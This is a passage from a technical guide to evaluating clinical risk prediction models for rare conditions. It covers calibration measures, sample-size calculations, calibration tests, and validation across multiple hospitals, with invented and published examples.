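For a published evaluation, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, net benefit with a decision curve, a calibration plot, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. They allow sensitivity and specificity to be reported together as descriptive measures, and likewise positive and negative predictive value. They advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and AUPRC for models that support medical decisions.

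When a condition is rare, evaluators should take the most care over the threshold and fix it before they see any results. Clinicians in the invented example would choose Rule 1 at a 5% threshold and Rule 2 at 10%, so anyone who picked the threshold afterwards could make either rule win. Evaluators also need a calibration plot, because a model can have a low Brier score and still give risks that are systematically too high or too low.

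## Measuring calibration when events are few

"Well calibrated" has more than one meaning, because a model's predictions can be correct on average but wrong for most individual patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration.

| Level | What must be true | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the prevalence | O:E ratio or calibration intercept |
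| Weak | In addition, the risks are neither too extreme nor too close together | Calibration slope |
| Moderate | Of the patients given any particular risk, that share have the event | Smoothed calibration curve |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of predictor values | No practical measure |

### The O:E ratio, the intercept and the slope

The O:E ratio divides the number of observed events by the sum of the predicted risks. Suppose the predicted risks of the 100,000 invented patients added up to 1,600 expected events. The population has 2,000 events, so the O:E ratio would be 1.25 and the predicted risks would be too low on average.

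The calibration intercept and slope come from two small logistic regressions, which the evaluator fits to the test patients. The manual of CalibrationCurves, a program on CRAN (the public archive of add-ons for the statistical language R), gives both equations. If L is the log-odds of the predicted risk and q is the actual probability of the event among patients with that predicted risk, they are

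ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + L

ln(q/(1 − q)) = c + b·L

In the first equation, L has a fixed coefficient of 1, so the regression can only shift all the risks up or down. The shift, a, is the calibration intercept, which is 0 when the average predicted risk is right and positive when the predicted risks are too low. In the second equation, the regression estimates both c and b, and b is the calibration slope. The constant c describes patients with an L of 0, meaning a predicted risk of 50%, and a model for a rare condition gives hardly anyone a risk that high. It is easy to report c as the calibration intercept by mistake.

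For a rare condition, the intercept (a) adds little to the O:E ratio. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so e^a is close to O:E. If a model gives everyone a risk of 1% and the true risk is 2%, the O:E ratio is 2 and e^a is 2.02. The two measures differ more as the condition becomes more common. In the ADNEX data, where 49% of the women had a malignant tumour, Van Calster and colleagues report an O:E ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81, which means the odds of cancer were on average more than twice what the model predicted.

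A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, usually because the developers overfitted the model. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.7 and is right about patients with a predicted risk of 2%. The actual risk is then 0.4% for patients with a predicted risk of 0.2%, and about 10.5% for those with a predicted risk of 20%. For patients with a predicted risk at the 5% decision threshold, the actual risk is 3.8%.

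Calibration needs both an overall measure, such as the O:E ratio or the intercept, and the slope, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Riley and colleagues tested their model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 further patients, 7% of whom died. The O:E ratio was excellent at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. ADNEX had a good slope of 0.93, but its predicted risks were clearly too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that did badly on both measures when doctors in Innsbruck tested it on 4,888 patients, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

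### Calibration curves

A model with an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 can still be wrong at particular levels of risk, because both regressions assume a straight line on the log-odds scale. A calibration curve does not need that assumption. It plots the observed frequency of the event against the predicted risk, and a perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. Evaluators usually draw the curve with a smoother such as loess, which estimates the frequency at each predicted risk from patients with similar predicted risks, giving the most similar patients the most weight.

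Many researchers plot a few grouped points instead, typically one for each tenth of the patients. With a rare condition, this wastes most of the information. In the invented population, the 11.2% of patients with the highest predicted risks have 70% of the events. One point would therefore average nearly everyone above the 5% threshold, from borderline patients to near-certain ones, and the remaining events would be spread across the other nine. Riley and colleagues show this in their heart attack data, where nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%. The smoothed curve showed that the model's worst errors were at even higher risks, where the grouped plot had no point. They add that a researcher can change how the plot looks by changing the number of groups.

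On a calibration plot 10 centimetres wide that runs from 0 to 100%, the risks below 5% fill only half a centimetre, but 88,800 of the 100,000 invented patients have risks in that range. The curve there can be wrong by a factor of two and still appear to touch the diagonal. On logarithmic axes, every doubling of risk takes up the same distance, so the difference between 1% and 2% is as visible as the difference between 20% and 40%. However, Riley and colleagues advise against uneven spacing because it could hide miscalibration in some regions, and a logarithmic scale does compress the high risks. It also cannot show an observed frequency of zero, which is common when events are few. The safest course is to print the ordinary square plot with a histogram of the predicted risks under it, and to add a second panel that enlarges the range in which clinicians make decisions.

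Each curve also needs a confidence band. In a synthetic-data example in the CRAN manual, the curve starts at a predicted risk of 0.6%, where the estimated observed frequency is 5%, with an interval from 0 to 18%. A reader who saw only the line might conclude that the model underestimates low risks ninefold, but the band is also compatible with a perfectly calibrated model. For small datasets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to assess only weak calibration, reporting just the intercept and slope.

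No realistic dataset is large enough to establish strong calibration. Ten yes-or-no predictors have 1,024 possible combinations. The 100,000 invented patients would provide about 98 patients and two events per combination, and a test on 5,000 patients would provide about five patients and usually no event. Strong calibration also requires the model to be entirely correct given its predictors. Evaluators can partly check for it by drawing separate calibration curves for important subgroups, as the ADNEX evaluators did for women before and after menopause.

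### Why ECE and ICI look reassuring

Two common measures reduce the calibration plot to one number. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is popular in machine learning, sorts patients into bins by predicted risk:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted risk|

The integrated calibration index (ICI), which is more common in medical statistics, uses the smoothed curve. It averages the absolute difference between each patient's predicted risk and the height of the curve at that risk. A variant, the estimated calibration index, averages the squared differences.

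The ECE and ICI are in units of absolute risk, and absolute errors are small when prevalence is low. A model that predicts a 1% risk for everyone when the true risk is 2% has an ECE and an ICI of only 0.01, yet it predicts half as many events as occur. A constant prediction of 2% scores a perfect 0 on both measures but does not distinguish between patients. The heart attack model's ICI of 0.017 was about a quarter of the average risk.

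Dividing the ECE or ICI by the prevalence helps. The model that predicts 1% instead of 2% then scores 0.5. Another option is to tighten the standard. The simulation study *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) reduced the margin for differences in ICI from 0.01 to 0.003 in scenarios where only 3% of patients had the event.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the first covers predicted risks from 0 to 10% and holds at least 89% of the invented patients. Errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose that half of the patients have a true risk of 1% and half have 3%, and that a model predicts 3% for the first half and 1% for the second. All the patients fall in the first bin, where the average predicted risk and the observed frequency are both 2%. The ECE is therefore 0, even though the model ranks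 the two halves backwards. The ICI would be 0.02. Bins with equal numbers of patients would also expose this error.

More bins bring a different problem. Even for a perfect model, the observed frequency in each bin differs from the predicted one by chance, and because ECE uses absolute differences, these errors add up instead of cancelling. If all true risks are close to the prevalence and the bins are of equal size, the ECE of a perfect model, as a share of the prevalence, is roughly

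0.8 × √(number of bins / number of events)

With 100 events and ten bins, a perfect model would have an ECE of 0.25 times the prevalence, or about 0.005 at a prevalence of 2%. With 100 bins, its ECE would be about 0.015, which is larger than that of the model that missed half of the expected events.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found by simulation that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the bias for equal-width and equal-size bins and used them to find an optimal number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared-error version of ECE fades only when the number of bins is small relative to the number of patients. For a rare condition, the number of bins should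 instead be small relative to the number of events, as the formula above suggests.

*V-ECE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid much of this bias. The evaluator first learns a correction for the model on separate data, then uses it to estimate the error on the test patients. The estimate of the average absolute error is unbiased as long as the correction raises every risk that is too low and lowers every risk that is too high, which is easier than getting the size of each correction right. But the method needs events both to learn the correction and to run the test, and a hospital with 100 events may not want to split them.

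### Calibration near the decision threshold

Some calibration errors don't change how a patient is treated. The heart attack model overestimated risks above 30% by 5 to 30 percentage points, but Riley and colleagues think it might still be useful. A doctor would treat patients at 40% and 60% risk the same way. Calibration was also very good between 5% and 10%, where Riley and colleagues expect the relevant thresholds to lie.

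Errors close to the threshold do change decisions. Suppose the invented model's risks are all half of what they should be. Clinicians who act at a predicted risk of 5% then act only on patients whose actual risk is at least 10%. They believe they are accepting up to 19 needless actions for each needed one, but at the margin they accept only nine, and they treat no one whose actual risk is between 5% and 10%. Van Calster and colleagues warn that miscalibration at the threshold can even make a model harmful, with a lower net benefit than acting on everybody or on nobody.

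An evaluator can check calibration near the threshold directly by comparing observed and expected events among patients with predicted risks around it, but there will be few events to compare. If 6% of the invented patients have predicted risks between 4% and 6%, a test on 5,000 patients includes 300 of them, with about 15 expected events. The 95% interval for the O:E ratio would run from about 0.61 to 1.64, so an actual risk of 5% could appear to be between 3% and 8%.

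### How many patients a validation needs

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for each main measure. The simplest is for the O:E ratio. With n patients and prevalence π, the standard error (SE) of its logarithm is about

SE = √((1 − π) / (nπ))

The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on the log scale and converts back. The results below are for a model with a true O:E ratio of 1, at a prevalence of 2%.

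| Patients | Expected events | 95% interval for the O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 25 | 0.68 to 1.47 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.82 to 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

An interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 requires a standard error of 0.051. This takes 385 patients at a prevalence of 50%, 3,461 at 10%, and about 18,800 at 2%. The required number of events changes much less, from 193 to 346 to 377. For a rare condition, it is close to 1/SE², so the evaluator can calculate the number of events first and then divide by the prevalence to get the number of patients.

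Riley and colleagues consider such a narrow interval too strict when events are rare, because the absolute difference is tiny. In their main example, a model for the failure of mechanical heart valves with a prevalence of 1.8%, they accept an interval for the O:E ratio from 0.62 to 1.62, for which 909 patients with 16 events would be enough. The upper end corresponds to an observed frequency of 2.9% instead of 1.8%. The same reasoning makes a small ECE look harmless. But if the O:E ratio were 1.62, a predicted risk of 5% would mean an actual risk of about 8%, and that difference would matter to a clinic with a 5% threshold.

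The calibration slope usually needs the largest sample. One can write the formula as

n = 1 / (SE² × M × V)

where M is the average of p(1 − p) over the patients and V is the variance of the log-odds L, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). When events are rare, M is small and n is large. A model that spreads patients over a wide range of risks has a larger V and needs fewer of them. The valve model has an M of 0.015 and needs 9,835 patients for an interval of 0.9 to 1.1. A model for blood clots in the leg, with a prevalence of 22%, has an M of 0.129 and needs 2,407.

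The formula for the AUROC uses only the expected AUROC, the prevalence and the number of patients. The formula for net benefit uses the prevalence, the threshold, and the expected sensitivity and specificity. The valve example gives these requirements.

| Measure (valve model, 1.8% prevalence) | Target 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.62 to 1.62 | 909 | 16 |
| AUROC | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4,252 | 77 |
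| Standardised net benefit, 8% threshold | 0.24 to 0.44 | 6,443 | 116 |
| Calibration slope | 0.9 to 1.1 | 9,835 | 177 |

The study needs at least the largest of these sample sizes. By the same formulas, a hospital with only 5,000 patients could still estimate this model's slope with an interval of about 0.86 to 1.14 and its AUROC with an interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. For Rule 1 in the invented population, about 5,600 patients would be enough to estimate standardised net benefit to within 0.1 at the 5% threshold.

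These calculations depend on the assumed distribution of predicted risks. When Riley and colleagues replaced the valve model's skewed distribution with a bell curve that looked similar on the published graph, the number of patients needed to estimate the calibration slope fell from 9,835 to 4,555. The bell curve implied a prevalence of 5% and a wider spread of risks. Checking whether the assumed distribution reproduces the expected prevalence would catch this mistake.

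Older advice was to collect at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated validation studies and found that even 200 of each can leave estimates imprecise, especially for calibration. For the blood clot model, they arrived at a sample size of 2,430 patients with 531 events, close to what the formula gives.

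Calibration curves need larger samples than any of these numbers. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend simulating at least 100 studies of the planned size, assuming the model is correct, and drawing all the curves on one plot. They did this for a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted to hospital with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. With 100 patients per study, the observed frequency on the curves ranged from 0 to 30% for predicted risks below 5%. With 949 patients and 408 events, the curves still spread over 5 to 15 percentage points in most regions. That may be acceptable when the prevalence is 43%, but for a condition with 2% prevalence and a 5% threshold, the differences that matter are smaller than that. Evaluators of models for rare conditions should therefore run the simulation with their own predicted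 risks and look mainly at the curves near the threshold.

### Bayesian sample sizes

The formulas require a single assumed value for the prevalence and for each performance measure, although these values are not known before the study. They also aim for an interval of the right width on average, so the interval in a particular study may be wider than intended. At 2% prevalence, a sample of 5,000 patients could easily contain 81 or 119 events instead of the expected 100.

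*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single values with probability distributions based on earlier studies. A computer draws possible true values from these distributions, simulates a validation study and records the width of each interval, repeating this thousands of times. The evaluator can then choose a sample size that gives the desired width either on average or with 90% probability.

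For the same covid-19 model, the older formulas required 1,056 patients, the number needed to estimate the calibration slope. With the newer method, requiring 90% assurance raised this to 1,181. But 306 patients were enough to be 90% sure of picking the best of three options at a 20% threshold: using the model, treating everybody or treating nobody.

They also calculated the expected net benefit the study would add by improving that choice. Dropping the requirement for the slope reduced the sample to 522 patients, which they recommend because increasing it to 1,181 would bring an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8%. This is a good argument if the hospital only needs to decide whether to use the model at one threshold, but it is weaker if doctors will use several thresholds or tell patients their predicted risks, because those risks must then be accurate. The example also has a prevalence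 of 43%. For rare conditions, prevalence and model performance are usually less certain beforehand, so the difference between average and assured precision may be larger.

### What calibration tests can and cannot prove

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test divides patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares observed with expected events in each. A small p-value is evidence against calibration. The test has little power in small samples, so a large p-value does not prove that the model is well calibrated, though researchers often treat it as proof.

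Suppose the invented model is tested on 5,000 patients and predicts 100 events, but the true O:E ratio is 1.2, so there will be about 120. By a standard approximation, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test would miss this error about two times in three. In a million patients, the test would usually give a significant result for an O:E ratio of 1.03, which would change hardly any decisions. In both cases, the p-value doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or by how much. Both Van Calster and colleagues and Riley and colleagues advise against the test.

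Newer tests detect miscalibration somewhat better than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Ebrahim compared 11 tests in simulations where the true risks were known, including the Cox test, which checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, the GiViTI test, based on a band around the calibration curve, and EDGE, which checks for a few typical patterns of error across the risk groups. When the true ICI was 0.01, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected the miscalibration 35% of the time, and the Cox, GiViTI and EDGE tests about 40 to 42%. At an ICI of 0.05, Cox, GiViTI and EDGE each detected it about 98% of the time. The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test, which also uses the patients' predictor values, was best at detecting small errors, finding them 56% of the time at an ICI of 0.01.

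These figures combine event rates from 3% to 30% and several sample sizes, so they are not the detection rates for a condition with a 2% event rate. Still, an ICI of 0.01 is a third of the average risk when the event rate is 3%, and the tests that use only outcomes and predicted risks missed errors of that size more than half the time. A better test can strengthen the evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but showing that it is calibrated well enough requires a confidence interval that excludes errors large enough to matter.

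### What to report and what to distrust

A report on calibration for a rare condition should include:

- the number of patients and events, and how the researchers chose the sample size
- the O:E ratio and calibration slope, with 95% intervals
- a smoothed calibration curve with a confidence band and a histogram of the predicted risks, plus an enlarged panel for low risks
- observed and expected events among patients near the decision threshold
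- the ECE or ICI, if used at all, next to the prevalence, with the number and type of bins or the smoothing method

Several signs suggest that a calibration result cannot be trusted:

- The only evidence is a non-significant test or a small ECE.
- The average predicted risk matches the prevalence exactly. The researchers may have adjusted the model on the same patients they tested it on.
- The test data contain far more events than the clinic will see. If researchers discard patients without the event until half of those left have it, a correct risk of 2% corresponds to an observed frequency of 50%.
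- The plot has only grouped points, and one point covers everyone above the threshold.
- The interval is too narrow for the number of events. For the heart attack model, Riley and colleagues print an interval of 1.01 to 1.02 for the O:E ratio, but with 2,716 deaths the formula from 2021 gives about 0.97 to 1.05.

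## Testing a model across sites

A test at one hospital gives one O:E ratio, one calibration slope and one AUROC, however many events it includes. Anyone who wants to use the model elsewhere also needs to know how much these results vary between hospitals. Whether an evaluator can measure that variation depends on how they divide the patients between training and testing.

### Four ways to divide the data

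The table runs from the weakest evidence about a new site to the strongest.

| Design | Test patients | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of pooled records | A random share of every site's patients | Whether the model has overfitted | Performance at a site outside the data |
| Split by time | Later patients from the same sites | Whether performance lasts as patients and practice change | Performance at a site outside the data |
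| Leaving out one site at a time | All the patients of one site, with a model built on the others | How much performance varies between unseen sites | Performance of the final model itself |
| Frozen model at outside sites | Patients at sites that took no part in development | Performance of the actual model at those sites | Performance in later years or at different kinds of site |

Testing on a random split gives optimistic estimates of performance at new sites. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random, with leaving out one source at a time in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained models to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm. K-fold cross-validation consistently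 overestimated performance at new sources, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time gave almost unbiased estimates, though they varied more. Some extra variability is unavoidable because five sources provide only five test results, however many ECGs each contains.

A split by time suits a hospital that has built a model for its own use. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes models of acute kidney injury built on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A random split of all ten years would have put early and late patients in both parts and hidden the drift. But a split by time, like a random split, cannot show how the model performs at other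 hospitals.

Leaving out one site at a time is also called internal-external cross-validation. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, used it to study models of heart failure at 225 general practices in England. They built each model on 224 practices and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every practice. The evaluator must redo, without the left-out site, every step that learns from the data, such as choosing predictors or filling in missing values. Otherwise information from the test patients leaks into the model. Sites that share equipment or records should be left out together. Leinonen and colleagues, for example, merged databases from the same place and treated them as one source.

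The method tests a procedure for building models, and the 225 models it produced in England all differ slightly. The model put into use is normally built on data from all the sites, so no site remains to test it. This hardly matters with 225 practices, because removing one barely changes the model, but it matters more with three hospitals, where each test model lacks about a third of the data.

A test at an outside site measures how the actual product performs only if the model is frozen, with its weights and data processing fixed in advance. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of site that took part. Hospitals that join research networks tend to have good records and enough staff to share them, while a small clinic may lack both.

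### When a model recognises the hospital

Another flaw of a random split across several hospitals is that a model can score well by working out where a patient was treated. The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

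| Test X-rays | AUROC of the jointly trained model |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The pooled AUROC is much higher than the AUROC at either hospital because it also counts pairs of patients from different hospitals. In about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from the NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high risk and every NIH X-ray the same low risk ranks all these pairs correctly without using the image of the lungs. Pairs from the same hospital are ties under this rule, and each tie counts as half correct. Zech and colleagues found that the rule had an AUROC of 0.861.

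Neural networks can easily identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Another network trained by Zech and colleagues did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right were a strong clue to the hospital, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify it.

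The researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only how the cases were split between the two hospitals changed.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals, pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
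| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models did better in the pooled test when the hospitals differed more in prevalence, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the models became worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% interval for the lowest AUROC, 0.641, runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

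The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading, but training on several hospitals was not itself a mistake. In the main experiment, the jointly trained model had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than the models trained on data from the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although 39 cases are too few to be sure of the order.

Smaller differences in prevalence also inflate the pooled AUROC. If two hypothetical hospitals each have 50,000 patients, with prevalences of 1% and 3%, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.63. An evaluator can avoid comparing patients from different hospitals by calculating the AUROC within each hospital and averaging the results. Differences between departments may still inflate this average. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia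 was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

Much of a model's score can come from such clues, as with a hip fracture model described by Van Calster and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.78 in a random split. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

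Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on large collections of tissue images and then adapted to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that features specific to the medical centre substantially influenced all ten models it examined. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such effects persist in current models. Researchers often measure the problem with PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The benchmark's robustness index is higher when the images a model places close together share a biological type and not just a medical centre.

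*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training to reduce the effect of stain and scanner differences raised the index of every model tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. A model with a higher index is less likely to rely on differences between hospitals, but its predicted risks may still be wrong at a new hospital.

### Errors that cancel when sites are pooled

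Pooling can also hide poor calibration. Suppose two hospitals each test the invented model on 50,000 patients, and the model predicts 1,000 events at each.

| Invented numbers | Expected events | Observed events | O:E ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 | 1.43 to 1.58 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

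The model is badly wrong at both hospitals, even though the pooled ratio is 1 and its interval is narrow. If the two hospitals have similar distributions of predicted risk, the pooled calibration curve can also lie on the diagonal. Adding more patients from the same two hospitals would only narrow the interval around 1.

If these errors are proportionally the same at all levels of risk, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% has an actual risk of about 2.5% at Hospital A and 7.5% at Hospital B. Clinicians who treat patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more would therefore treat too many patients at Hospital A and too few at Hospital B.

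### The average site and the next site

An evaluator with results from many sites can summarise them by random-effects meta-analysis. This method assumes that each site has its own true value, such as its own O:E ratio, and that these values vary around an average. The standard deviation of the true values between sites is called τ (tau). Each site's result also contains chance error, measured by its standard error (SE). The evaluator estimates τ by checking how much more the results vary than chance alone would explain, and then takes a weighted average in which each site has the weight

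weight = 1 / (τ² + SE²)

Large sites therefore get more weight, but no site can dominate when τ is large. The calculation works best on scales where the values are roughly symmetrical around the average. Takada and colleagues used the logarithm of the O:E ratio, the log-odds of the AUROC, and the untransformed calibration slope.

The result has two intervals. If m is the weighted average, k is the number of sites and SE(m) is the standard error of the average, they are

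95% confidence interval = m ± 1.96 × SE(m)

95% prediction interval = m ± t × √(τ² + SE(m)²)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. It is about 2.31 for 10 sites and 2.05 for 30. The confidence interval describes the average over all sites. The prediction interval describes the true value at one new site of the same general kind, so a hospital needs this interval when deciding whether to adopt a model.

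Suppose ten sites test the invented model. The average ln(O:E) is 0, which corresponds to an O:E ratio of 1. The between-site standard deviation τ is 0.3, and each site has a standard error of 0.1, about what 5,000 patients with 100 events would give. Each result then has a total variance of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, so SE(m) is √(0.10/10) = 0.1. The confidence interval on the log scale is ±0.196, or 0.82 to 1.22 as a ratio. The prediction interval is ±2.31 × √(0.09 + 0.01) = ±0.73, or 0.48 to 2.07 as a ratio.

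| Number of sites (invented numbers) | Average O:E ratio, 95% confidence interval | O:E ratio at a new site, 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.48 to 2.07 |
| 30 | 0.89 to 1.12 | 0.53 to 1.87 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.56 to 1.80 |

Adding more sites makes the estimate of the average O:E ratio more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between hospitals. Larger sites don't narrow the prediction interval much either. With 50,000 patients at each of the ten sites instead of 5,000, it would still be 0.48 to 2.07, so a predicted risk of 5% at a new site could mean an actual risk of about 2.4% to 10%. Even if the average and τ were known exactly, nearly half of all new sites would have an O:E ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25.

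The general practices that Takada and colleagues studied differed by almost as much. Their simplest heart failure model used only age, sex, smoking and ethnicity. Its average O:E ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 0.99, but the prediction interval ran from 0.60 to 1.53. Discrimination was more stable, with an average AUROC of 0.79 and a prediction interval of 0.74 to 0.84, using a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time.

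The intervals also helped to compare ways of building the model. Adding four predictors raised the average AUROC to 0.81 and narrowed the prediction interval for the O:E ratio to 0.64–1.41. Adding curved effects and interactions between the predictors then increased the number of estimated coefficients from 8 to 66, but left the average AUROC unchanged and widened the interval to 0.57–1.53. The added complexity made the model's calibration less predictable at new practices, which a comparison of average AUROCs would not have shown.

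The prediction interval can also show whether one correction would work everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from covid-19 tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average calibration slope was 0.50, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66, so the predicted risks were too extreme almost everywhere. The average O:E ratio was 0.65, but its prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. Lowering every predicted risk by the same factor would therefore help on average but make predictions worse at hospitals where the risks were already too low.

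Rare conditions make these calculations harder. If a clinic tests a model on 100 patients at 2% prevalence, there is a 13% chance that none will have an event, and the logarithm of an O:E ratio of 0 is undefined. Dropping such clinics would remove the lowest ratios and bias the average upwards. A regression that uses the event counts from all sites together avoids this problem. The raw spread of results also differs from τ because it includes sampling error. If the model predicted only 20 events at each site, the values of ln(O:E) would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 even if the model was perfectly calibrated everywhere.

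### Calibration curves for many sites

A calibration curve can have a prediction interval too. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, developed three ways to draw one:

- Grouped: divide each site's patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and average the sites' results for each group.
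- Two-stage: draw a smoothed curve for each site, then run a meta-analysis of the curves' heights at each of 100 predicted risks.
- Mixed model: fit one regression to all the patients, with a common curve and a deviation from it for each site.

They applied the three methods to a version of ADNEX without the CA125 blood marker, using data from 2,489 women with ovarian tumours at 17 hospitals, which they combined into 14 centres. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. The model appeared to underestimate risk on average under all three methods, but the methods gave different results for how much the centres varied.

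In simulations, the mixed model and the two-stage method with splines (smooth curves made of joined segments) came closest to the true average curve. Ignoring the differences between sites gave considerably worse results. Barreñada and colleagues recommend the two-stage method with splines for the average curve and its prediction interval. They recommend the mixed model for the curves of individual sites, which uses data from the other sites when one has few patients.

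None of the methods gave reliable prediction intervals in every scenario. The intervals were usually too narrow, especially when sites had few events and at predicted risks far from the prevalence. When sites had few events, adding sites made most of the intervals worse. The simulations had an overall event rate of 30%, so there is little reason to expect better results at 2%. The two-stage method's default settings are also a poor fit for rare conditions. It compares the curves at 100 predicted risks, but only 5 of these are at or below 5%, where most of the invented patients are. An evaluator would need to choose more points at low risks, and should treat the resulting interval as a minimum for the true spread.

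Barreñada and colleagues also warn against calling a model "well calibrated" only because its average curve lies close to the diagonal. The average curve for the two invented hospitals would lie close to it.

### When patient records cannot leave the hospital

A meta-analysis doesn't need patient records, which privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing. Each hospital can run the frozen model on its own patients and send the numbers of patients, expected events and observed events, along with the AUROC, the calibration slope and their standard errors. If it also sends the numbers of true and false positives at agreed thresholds, the evaluator can calculate net benefit. The second stage of the two-stage method needs only the heights of each hospital's calibration curve and their standard errors. The evaluator must request all of this in advance, because examining a new subgroup or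 threshold later would require going back to the hospitals.

Sometimes a hospital can share only a summary of its patients, such as their average age and the percentage with diabetes. An evaluator with full records from a second hospital can weight the second hospital's patients so that their averages match the summary, then measure the model's performance in the weighted group. This estimates the effect of a different case mix, but only for the characteristics in the summary. It also assumes that patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both hospitals. If the first hospital codes diagnoses differently, or its patients are at higher risk for reasons that nobody recorded, the estimate will be wrong, and the error is likely to be largest for calibration.

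### A model tested at 45 hospitals

Some models hold up across many sites. In *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk*, Lou, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen model called S-PATH on nearly 3.3 million operations at 45 US hospitals. S-PATH predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion during surgery. Transfusions were rare, with a median hospital rate of 1.5% of operations.

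The median AUROC was 0.929, and the middle half of the hospitals had values between 0.915 and 0.946. The usual method, which uses only how often each type of operation has required blood at that hospital, had a median AUROC of 0.857. At a sensitivity of about 96%, S-PATH recommended preparatory blood tests for a median of 32.5% of patients, compared with 51.6% for the usual method.

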